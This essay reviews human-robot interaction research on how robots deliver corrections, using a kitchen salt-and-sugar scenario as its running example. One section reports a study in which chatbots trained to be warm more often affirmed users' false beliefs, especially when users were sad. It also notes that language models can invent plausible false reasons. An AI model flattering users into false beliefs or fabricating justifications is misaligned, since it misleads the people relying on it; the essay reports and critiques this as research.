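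People who dealt with the robot were also more interested in the task than people who dealt with the human, which Marx and colleagues attribute to the novelty of getting feedback from a robot. The feedback can't explain the difference, because it was there before anyone received feedback, when the robot's groups averaged 5.22 and 4.97 out of 7 for interest and the human's groups averaged 4.78 and 4.32. Novelty may well still be the reason. Marx and colleagues leave open whether people who are less aroused by a robot's criticism are also less likely to change what they do.

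### Embarrassed by a robot's taste in art

In *Embarrassment in HRI* (Salem and Sumi, 2026), a robot embarrasses people and then has to deal with their embarrassment. Ninety-six students at a Japanese university talked about art with a Furhat robot, which had either a human-like or an anime-like face. A hidden operator ran most of the conversation. The robot showed each student five famous paintings, including the *Mona Lisa* and *The Scream*, and asked which they disliked most. Whichever painting the student named, the robot replied that it was the best of the five, the favourite of art students, and by the most respected artist in the field. The robot then made one of three remarks.

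| Robot's attitude | What it said | Embarrassment (1 to 7) | Rise in skin conductance | Opinion of the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Ok, I got it." | 3.06 | 3.70 | 91.8 |
| Empathic | "But it's okay. Please do not worry about it." | 2.84 | 2.70 | 89.5 |
| Ridiculing | "Maybe it's because you do not know much about art." | 2.72 | 4.96 | 74.3 |

Students had a much lower opinion of the ridiculing robot and reported more disgust, at 4.25 out of 7 compared with 2.47 for the neutral robot and 2.31 for the empathic one. But the three remarks made no significant difference to embarrassment (p = 0.75) or skin conductance (p = 0.22). Salem and Sumi see promise in the empathic remark because it produced the lowest skin conductance and the lowest scores on a second embarrassment questionnaire, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

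The face mattered even less. Students rated their embarrassment at 3.08 with the human-like face and 2.67 with the anime one, not a significant difference, and skin conductance was almost identical. Heart rate rose more with the anime face, the opposite of what Salem and Sumi expected. They explain this by citing evidence that men's hearts slow down when they are embarrassed. That may be right, but if embarrassment can either raise or lower heart rate, heart rate can't be used to judge which face was more embarrassing.

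The robot may not have embarrassed people much. Students said they mainly felt interest and surprise. Their skin conductance was higher than at rest, but they had rested to calming music, and an ordinary conversation might have raised it as much. A comparison group whose robot accepted their choice of painting would have settled this. Salem and Sumi also recruited only students who called themselves shy, who should have been easier to embarrass than most.

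The strongest sign of embarrassment is that the students most often responded by justifying their choice (22%), changing the subject (19%) or accepting that they had failed (10%). Goffman described these kinds of repair between people, so the students seem to have cared at least a little about how they looked to a robot. They had nothing real to be embarrassed about, though, because no one can be wrong about which painting they dislike in the way that a cook can be wrong about adding a spoonful of salt to batter.

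Salem and Sumi raise a good objection to their own empathic robot, which is that saying "it's okay" implies that something might not have been okay. Students reported slightly more shame after that remark than after the neutral one, though again the difference could be chance. The men also rated the empathic robot's character well below the neutral one's (66 and 80), while the women rated it a little higher (86 and 81). Each of these groups had only 16 people, so this is a hint at most. It does fit Goffman's point that people often help somebody who has lost composure by carrying on as if they hadn't noticed. After telling an embarrassed cook about the salt, the robot could ask whether the oven is hot yet.

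### A robot that takes a scolding

Sometimes the user is angry with the robot itself. In *Robots can defuse high-intensity conflict situations* (Frederiksen and Stoy, 2025), 105 people scolded a small, square robot with animated eyes on a phone screen. They had heard that this delivery robot had damaged their front door and had just failed to bring their order for the fifth time. The robot estimated how angry each person was from the volume of their voice, their words and their facial expression, and reacted more strongly the angrier they seemed. Each person saw it look sorry in one of five ways: backing away, tilting its body, turning its lights from green to blue, making sad noises or lowering its eyebrows.

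People gave the robot an average of 6.9 out of 10 for understanding that they were scolding it. The robot scored highest, about 8, when it backed away. Even the coloured lights worked reasonably well, which is useful for robots that have no face.

The ratings don't show that the robot's reactions calmed people. Frederiksen and Stoy didn't measure whether participants became less angry, and no one scolded an unresponsive robot for comparison. Much of the anger was also acted. Posters on the walls suggested negative phrases, and the researchers often joined in the scolding until participants felt able to continue alone.

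The robot in this scenario was also at fault, so remorse suited it. Suppose instead that a robot correctly warns a cook about the salt, and the cook shouts at it to stay out of the way. If the robot shrinks back with lowered eyebrows, the cook could reasonably think it has withdrawn the warning. Frederiksen and Stoy also had the robot keep facing the person and follow them with its eyes, to show that it was listening. A robot that is right could do the same, let the cook finish, and then repeat that the container holds salt.

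### Sad users and warm machines

None of these robot experiments made people sad before correcting them. Chatbot research suggests that sad users may be less likely to be corrected in the first place.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style without changing their meaning. They trained five language models on the rewritten replies. Before and after this training, they tested the models on questions with known answers about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. To some of the questions they added a remark about the user's feelings, a mistaken belief, or both. In one example, a user says they have been feeling down about everything, asks whether the Earth is flat, and adds that they think it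 is.

The table shows how much more often the models were wrong after the warmth training than before it.

| What the message contained | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question and any emotion | 8.9 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a mistaken belief | 11.0 |
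| The question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's false belief. The gap was widest when the user was sad, but anger and happiness did not widen it significantly. Sadness in particular seems to have made the warm models more likely to agree, much as people are reluctant to contradict a friend who is struggling.

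The warm models retained their factual knowledge. They scored about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on one test. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These stayed about as accurate as the original models or became more accurate, so retraining itself is unlikely to have caused the warm models' loss of accuracy.

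A designer who only writes "be warm" in a robot's instructions takes a smaller risk. When Ibrahim and colleagues tried this, errors were fewer and less consistent, but when the user stated a false belief, accuracy still fell by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in another. Newer models have replaced the ones in this study, so designers would need to test the model they plan to use.

Ibrahim told PsyPost, in *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic*, that the lesson is that a warm answer is no more likely to be reliable than a cool one, not that "warmth is bad". Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' responses, though they don't know whether that would preserve both warmth and honesty.

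This matters most for companion robots, because many of their users will be lonely or bereaved and their makers have good reason to make the robots warm. Ordinary accuracy tests would miss the problem because they don't include users' feelings or false beliefs. In a better test, a user who sounds miserable would mention in passing that they have doubled their dose because they think the doctor must have meant two tablets.

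### Changing the mood and the wording together

No robot experiment appears to have varied both the user's emotion and the wording of the robot's correction, which researchers would need to do to learn whether upset people need different wording. The closest study, Yang and Dorneich's *Evaluating Human–Automation Etiquette Strategies to Mitigate User Frustration*, used a computer tutor.

Yang and Dorneich had 40 university students each solve 20 mathematics problems of roughly equal difficulty. To frustrate the students on half of the problems, they labelled those "easy" and set a time limit, with beeps as it ran out. The tutor gave its feedback baldly, with positive politeness, with negative politeness, as a hint, or not at all.

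Students who weren't especially frustrated scored higher with bald or positively polite feedback than with negative politeness, hints or silence. Frustrated students scored lower in every condition, and the wording made much less difference. Yang and Dorneich conclude that the best wording depends on whether the user is frustrated. The effect of wording on scores did change significantly with frustration (p = 0.013), but its effect on motivation, confidence and satisfaction did not. Frustrated students were more satisfied with positively polite feedback than with any other kind, and that style had also done well with calm students.

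This evidence gives little reason to build a robot that changes its manner whenever a user looks upset. Some of the frustrated students ran out of time before they could finish, which may be why no style of feedback improved their scores. The students also wanted help with a hard problem, whereas the cook reaching for the salt hasn't asked for help.

A kitchen version could fill the gap. Participants would write about a time when they were angry, sad or embarrassed, or about an ordinary day, and then bake something with a robot next to them. The researchers would switch some of the containers beforehand. When a participant picked one up, the robot would correct them plainly, with an apology, or after a remark about how they seemed to be feeling. Some corrections would have to be false, to show whether participants were considering what the robot said or simply obeying it. The researchers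 would record whether participants put the container down, whether they tasted the contents first, and how they felt about the robot afterwards. Skin conductance and a short questionnaire would show whether the writing had produced the intended emotion.

Such an experiment would have to be larger than the escape-room experiment, which had 46 people. For example, suppose researchers wanted to test whether acknowledging a feeling raises acceptance by 20 percentage points more among angry people than among calm ones. By the standard sample-size calculation, they would need nearly 200 people in each of four groups if they corrected each person once. They would need fewer people if they corrected each one several times.

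### Acknowledging the feeling first

People who deal with someone upset often acknowledge the feeling first and correct the mistake second. This sounds sensible, and it is roughly what people do with one another. In *Neutral by Default?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 50 people played a conversational agent and replied aloud to recordings of an angry, a sad and a frightened speaker. Most replies were neutral or mildly positive in tone, and people rarely answered anger with anger. The sad speaker drew the most soothing replies. Ma and colleagues recommend that an agent open neutrally, and that with sad users it briefly match the mood before becoming more positive.

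The recordings couldn't react, so the experiment shows what people say to someone in distress but not whether it helps. The speakers also hadn't made a mistake, which makes it easier to be sympathetic. One had just been betrayed by a friend, and another had come across a dead body in the woods.

One way the rule can go wrong is that sympathy for the feeling turns into agreement with the belief. A robot that says "It's been an awful day, and that one is salt" acknowledges the user's feeling and still corrects the mistake, but the warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained often offered only the sympathy. A designer could guard against this by having the robot decide what the correction will say before it adds anything kind, and by checking afterwards that the correction is still there.

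The robot may also misread the feeling, or read it correctly and make things worse by mentioning it. A calm cook may be annoyed to hear "I can see you're upset." An embarrassed cook with guests in the room would probably prefer that the robot not mention the embarrassment. The rule seems most promising for sadness, and for anger the robot has caused, when it can apologise for something specific. For embarrassment, a quick correction and a change of subject may be kinder.

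Acknowledging the feeling also takes time. Let *p* be the chance that the user accepts a correction that comes at once, *a* the chance that they accept one that follows an acknowledgement, and *q* the chance that the damage is done while the robot is still being sympathetic. Acknowledging first prevents more mistakes only if:

a × (1 − q) > p

If expressing sympathy first raises acceptance of a correction from 70% to 80%, it is worth the delay only when *q*, the chance that the delay makes the correction too late, is below 12.5%. Nobody has measured whether sympathy raises acceptance. The severity of the harm doesn't affect this threshold, because the harm is the same whether or not the robot expresses sympathy first. The choice depends instead on how soon the mistake becomes irreversible. A robot has time for a kind word if the user plans to take a dangerous dose tonight, but not if the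 user is already tipping a harmless spoonful of salt towards the batter.

A soothing manner may be a mistake when a warning is urgent. In Moshkina's (2021) *Improving Request Compliance through Robot Affect*, a humanoid robot asked people to evacuate during a mock search-and-rescue exercise. They responded earlier and moved faster when the robot's body language expressed nervousness or fear. So a robot that tells an angry cook "Stop, that's bleach" should sound alarmed too, and address the cook's anger after the bottle is down.

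The robot can often avoid the delay by giving the correction first and acknowledging the person's mood second. For example, "That's salt. Rough phone call?" warns the cook before they pour and still shows that the robot noticed they were upset. None of these experiments tested this order, though it would be easy to add to the kitchen study.

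## Ways to deliver an unwelcome truth besides choosing softer words

A kitchen robot that says "That is salt" can also point at the container. It can give a reason or leave the cook to ask for one. If the cook ignores the warning, the robot can repeat it or drop the matter, and if a guest is in the room, it can wait. Such choices can affect how people respond to a correction. People liked a disagreeing robot better when its voice came from a separate box, and several of those who heard Pepper's correction about the coloured balls wanted a fuller explanation.

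### Referring to what the robot saw

*In the same boat* (Fischer, Jensen and Zitzmann, 2022) tested whether people are more likely to take a robot's advice when it shows that it shares their surroundings. Eighty people interacted with a robot that could show this by tracking their faces, giving feedback as they acted, commenting on and gesturing towards things around them, and referring back to earlier parts of the conversation. The spoken and gestural references in particular made people more likely to follow its suggestions.

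A kitchen robot may need to mention or point to something that it and the cook can both see, as well as watch the cook attentively. Where it looks as it speaks may matter too. *Gaze-Speech Coordination Influences the Persuasiveness of Human-Robot Dialog in the Wild* (Fischer, Langedijk and colleagues, 2020) reports that coordinating a robot's gaze with its speech influenced how persuasive it was.

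Suppose somebody swapped the salt and the sugar while the cook was out of the kitchen. The robot could say "That is salt" or "I saw the containers change places while you were out." With the second reply, the robot explains how it knows. It also implies that the cook was right until recently, which makes the mistake less embarrassing without weakening the claim.

The second sentence may also be more believable. In the earlier calculation, a cook who is 98% sure the container holds sugar, and thinks the robot is right 90% of the time, should still be 84% sure after a bare "That is salt." A robot can easily misread a label, but it is less likely to report a swap that never happened. If the cook therefore thinks the fuller statement is 99% likely to be right, they should be only 33% sure of the sugar after hearing it, and should put the container down.

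That reasoning fails if the robot makes up its reasons. A language model can produce a plausible detail as easily as a true one, and a false correction is worse when it comes with convincing details. A designer could prevent this by letting the robot cite only events in its own records. Even true details have a drawback, because "I saw" reminds the cook that the robot watches and records what happens in the kitchen.

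Giving reasons doesn't always help. When a healthcare robot and its user disagreed about the time, the robot's explanations changed whom people blamed but not whether they would follow the robot. *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interaction* (Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid, 2025) also found that a robot's explanations had no significant effect on trust. People trusted the robot more when they had more control during a conflict with it.

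These results don't necessarily contradict those of Fischer, Jensen and Zitzmann, who measured whether people followed advice. A reason can change what someone does without changing how much they trust the robot. The healthcare robot also based its explanation on the disputed records, whereas a cook can look at the containers. The finding about control suggests adding an offer such as "Do you want to taste it?", which lets the cook settle the question.

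### Asking again after a refusal

If the cook hears the warning and carries on, the robot has to decide whether to insist. Research on robots that need people to move out of the way offers some guidance. *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* (Babel, Kraus and Baumann, 2021) compared fifteen strategies in two online experiments, one set in a train station (61 people) and one in a home (93 people). In both, a cleaning robot needed space that a person was using. The strategies included explaining the robot's goal, pointing out how the person would benefit, making a joke, coming closer, annoying the person until they moved, giving an order and making a threat.

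Positive and neutral strategies were more acceptable and more effective than negative ones. Threats and commands provoked fear and reactance. In the train station, people found a strategy more acceptable if they thought it polite and trusted the robot, but whether they complied depended on interpersonal power, so a robot could gain compliance with a strategy people did not find acceptable.

The evidence is mixed on whether a robot persuades people better by moving closer. Babel and colleagues cite research in which persuasive messages between people worked worst at less than 0.6 metres and best at 1.2 to 1.5 metres. They also cite a study in which people complied more with a humanoid robot that came within their personal space. In a kitchen, it is also safer for the robot to keep its distance, because the cook may be holding a knife or a hot pan.

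The team then tested what happens when a robot makes a second request. Fifty-seven people, mostly psychology students, sorted dishes onto a kitchen shelf in virtual reality. They had eight seconds to put each item in the right place, or the pile grew. With nine items left, a humanoid robot came in and said it would like to continue cleaning there. It then made a polite appeal, mentioned the benefit of a clean kitchen, or gave a command. If the person hadn't stepped aside after ten seconds, it tried one of the other two. A control group heard only that the robot wanted to clean.

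Everyone went through this twice. The table compares sequences that began with an appeal or a benefit with those that began with a command.

| Outcome | First encounter | Second encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Acceptability of the robot's behaviour | Higher without an opening command, by 0.99 standard deviations | No significant difference |
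| Politeness | Higher, by 0.53 | No significant difference |
| Trust | Higher, by 1.15 | No significant difference |
| Fear | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Starting with a command lowered people's ratings of the robot at first without clearly getting more of them to move. Compliance mostly ranged from 40% to 60%. An appeal followed by a command got 10 to 20 percentage points more compliance than the control group, and the researchers suggest studying that sequence for emergencies. But each group had only seven to nine people, so the gap amounts to one or two people. The differences in ratings might have disappeared by the second encounter because people got used to the robot, or because the groups were too small to show a lasting effect.

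One participant gave way to the command, explaining, "Otherwise, he'll keep bugging me for another five minutes." Another was about to step aside when the robot's first command irritated her, and she moved only after the second, politer request. Neither learned anything from the robot's insistence. That hardly matters if the robot only has to clean the floor, but a cook who puts down the container to stop the nagging may still believe it holds sugar and pick it up again later.

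The robot in these experiments was also asking for a favour. In virtual reality, 61% of participants thought their own task was more important than the robot's, and 12% thought the opposite. A warning about salt serves the cook's own task, so the cook has less reason to refuse and the robot has a better reason to try again. If the cook ignored "That is salt" because they didn't believe it, the robot can add new information, such as how the containers were swapped. Saying "Put that down" would give the cook no new reason to believe the warning.

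The experiment also gives modest support to stopping early. People who moved after one polite appeal rated the robot as more acceptable and more polite than those who then heard a command. The first group may have been more agreeable, although the two groups had not differed beforehand in how much they accepted or trusted the robot. Either way, if the cook puts the container down on hearing "salt", the robot can save the rest of its explanation until the cook asks.

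### Correcting someone in front of others

A correction can also affect the people who overhear it. *New study shows that a robot's feedback can shape human relationships* (Dolan, 2025) describes two experiments by Ting-Han Lin and colleagues in which pairs of strangers discussed eight questions, such as what matters most in a life well lived. Each person first answered alone, a robot agreed or disagreed with each answer, and the pair then settled on a joint answer. The robot either treated both people the same way or agreed with one and disagreed with the other.

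Lin and colleagues compared the idea that criticism spoils the mood for everybody with the psychologist Fritz Heider's balance theory, which concerns relationships among three parties. If each positive relationship counts as +1 and each negative one as −1, the group is balanced when the three numbers multiply to +1. When a robot disagrees with both people, its two relationships multiply to +1, so balance requires the people to like each other. If the robot sides with one of them, the product is −1, and they must dislike each other for the group to be balanced.

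In the first experiment, 172 visitors to a museum in the United States met the humanoid robot NAO in pairs. NAO summarised each person's answer before judging it, and its disagreements grew stronger, ending with remarks such as "I am fundamentally opposed with your viewpoint." The pairs felt closer to each other when NAO was positive and more distant when it was consistently negative. Equal treatment was not the main influence on their closeness, although people found NAO more discomforting when it took sides.

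In the second experiment, 150 university students in Israel interacted with a robot that looked like a jointed lamp and could only nod or shake its head. This time, equal treatment brought pairs closer and unequal treatment pushed them apart, as balance theory predicts. Pairs felt closest when the robot disagreed with both of them, apparently because it gave them a common enemy.

The researchers think NAO's spoken criticism was strong enough to sour the conversation, while people didn't take the lamp as seriously. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments differed in country, participants, appearance and speech. Having the lamp speak NAO's lines to the same museum visitors would show whether the words or the body made the difference.

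Both patterns suggest some risk that a robot who tells a cook "That is salt" in front of a guest will drive the two apart, because the remark is negative and singles out one of them. But one remark about a container is much milder than eight rounds of judgement on somebody's views about life, and a host and guest who already know each other are probably harder to drive apart than two strangers. The cook's embarrassment in front of the guest may be the bigger problem.

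The robot's feedback did not significantly change how the pairs reached their joint answers in either experiment. So in matters of opinion, a robot that disagrees with someone in front of others may upset people without changing the outcome. It could wait until the guest has left to give its view of the menu, but it can't wait to mention the salt, because the guest is going to eat the cake.

A designer could make the correction less personal. If a cook mistakes salt for sugar, the robot could send the correction to the cook's watch, provided the cook will look in time. It could also tell the whole room, "The container on the left is salt." If the cook and a guest are arguing about which container holds the sugar, that sentence settles the argument without the robot saying "your guest is right", though both will know who was right. No experiment has tested these options.

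A robot can also use an audience to put pressure on a person. Babel and colleagues included drawing public attention to someone among their strategies for the train station. In a home, a robot that corrected the cook by embarrassing them in front of a guest would be very unwelcome, and the cook would learn to send it out of the room before guests arrived.

### Bad news that is nobody's mistake

In *Here Comes the Bad News*, Hoorn and Winter (2017) studied how people react when a robot doctor delivers a diagnosis. They showed 134 Dutch people a video in which Alice, a robot with a girl's face and a young woman's voice, told the viewer they had Bekhterev's disease, a rheumatic condition. They compared the reactions with those of 115 people in an earlier experiment who had watched a human doctor follow the same scripts.

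| Average rating (1 to 7) | Robot doctor | Human doctor |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor | 4.11 | 3.57 |
| The message | 4.99 | 3.55 |
| Intention to follow the treatment | 5.61 | 5.28 |

The robot did better on all three, but the last difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), and a Bayesian analysis slightly favoured no difference. The quality of life that viewers expected did not differ significantly between the two doctors. Hoorn and Winter suggest that a robot may be more credible because it doesn't show strong emotion, and that using one would spare doctors a stressful task.

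The comparison involved only one doctor and one robot, so it can't show how people react to robots and doctors in general. A different doctor might have done better than Alice. The viewers were also imagining a diagnosis, and a patient who has just received one may want somebody who can answer questions and stay in the room.

The scripts also varied in wording, with some using plain terms such as "good" or "bad" and others using negations such as "not bad" or "not good". With the robot, negations raised viewers' expected quality of life by 1.67 points on average. With the human doctor, the difference was 0.41 points and not significant. This could mean that a robot's phrasing comforts people or that it misleads them. Some of the scripts also differed in substance, since saying that quality of life "will not improve" is literally a milder prediction than saying it "will deteriorate".

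Applying these results to the cook is risky because a diagnosis differs from a correction. Patients usually haven't done anything foolish by falling ill, so the news hurts because of what it means for their future rather than how it makes them look. They went to the doctor to find out what was wrong, while the cook asked the robot nothing. They may also have no firm belief for the doctor to overturn. Patients have time to absorb the news and come back with questions (the script offered another appointment in about two weeks), but the cook has a few seconds to put down the container.

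However, a mistake is often easier to put right than an illness. A robot that tells the cook about the salt can also point to the sugar. The cook probably benefits more from quick, practical help than from sympathy, while the patient may benefit more from sympathy.

The two kinds of news overlap when a mistake has harmed the person who made it. If a user has taken a double dose of their medicine, a robot could begin with what has happened and what to do next, as in "You've had two tablets today instead of one. Let's call the pharmacist now." It can discuss how the mix-up happened once the user is safe and may be better able to talk about it. This order is a judgement about priorities, not a finding from Hoorn and Winter's study, whose viewers had made no mistake.

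### The salt in three situations

This example combines these choices. The salt and sugar containers were swapped while the cook was out of the kitchen. The robot saw the swap and is certain which is which. In the tables below, "experiment" means a study with robots supports the choice, though usually in a setting other than correction. "Judgement" means the choice rests on reasoning or on how people treat one another.

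In the first version, the cook is calm, alone and in no hurry.

| Moment | What the robot does | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cook picks up the salt, well away from the bowl | Waits two seconds | The cook may catch the mistake without help | Judgement, based on Goffman's account of tact |
| The cook reaches for a spoon | Points and says, "Sorry to interrupt, but that one is salt." | The gesture shows which container it means, and the apology leaves the fact at full strength | Experiments on advice (gesture) and refusals (apology) |
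| The cook says that this is where the sugar goes | "It was there this morning. I saw the containers change places while you were out." | Shows that the cook's belief was reasonable and explains how the robot knows | Experiment on advice for referring to shared surroundings; judgement for the rest |
| The cook still looks doubtful | "Do you want to taste it?" | Leaves the cook in control and doesn't depend on trust | Experiment for giving control; judgement for tasting |
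| The cook tastes it and laughs | "They do look alike. Is the oven hot yet?" | Accepts the cook's good humour and moves on | Judgement |

The robot doesn't say who swapped the containers. Naming a flatmate would save the cook's face by embarrassing the flatmate, and the cook can ask if they want to know.

In the second version, the cook has just finished an argument with the landlord on the phone. The spoon is already in the salt.

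| Moment | What the robot does | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cook lifts the spoon | "That's salt." | There is no time to acknowledge the anger first | Judgement |
| The cook tells the robot to stay out of it | Keeps facing the cook and lets them finish | Backing away could look like withdrawing the warning | Judgement |
| The spoon moves towards the bowl | "It's salt. The containers changed places while you were out." | Adds a reason instead of giving an order | Experiments on requests for avoiding commands; judgement for adding a reason |
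| If the cook stops | "Rough phone call?" | Shows concern once it can no longer delay the warning | Judgement |
| If the cook pours anyway | Doesn't warn them a third time | The cook has heard the fact twice, and only a cake is at stake | Judgement |

The robot should let the cook finish speaking only while the spoon isn't moving, and should interrupt if it starts to move. The robot should also be especially sure of its facts here, because an angry cook might obey without checking, as the escape-room students may have done.

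In the third version, the container in the sugar's place holds powdered bleach, and the cook is about to lick the spoon.

| Moment | What the robot does | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The spoon is near the cook's mouth | Shouts "Stop! That's bleach!" with alarmed body language | Stops the hand first, then gives the reason | Experiment on evacuation for the alarmed body language; judgement for the words |
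| The cook keeps going | "Put it down!" | A short order is clear, and resentment matters less than poisoning | Judgement |
| A guest is listening | Shouts anyway | The guest may be able to help, and saving face can wait | Judgement |
| The cook puts the spoon down | "Thank you. Did any of it touch your mouth or hands?" | Rewards the response and checks for harm | Experiments on requests for thanking; judgement for the question |
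| The cook is safe | "Sorry for shouting." | Apologises for the manner, not for the warning | Judgement |

The robot no longer offers a taste, although that was the best line in the calm version. A robot should suggest tasting only when it knows that anything likely to be in the container is harmless.

The robot may also have to shout before it is certain. In the earlier comparison between speaking and staying silent, suppose that swallowing bleach does 100 units of harm, a false correction does 1 and the interruption does 0.1. The robot should then speak if it thinks the chance that the container holds bleach is above about 1.1%. At that level of confidence, it can honestly shout "Stop! That might be bleach!" but not "That's bleach!", which would overstate what it knows. The cook can put the spoon down while the robot checks.
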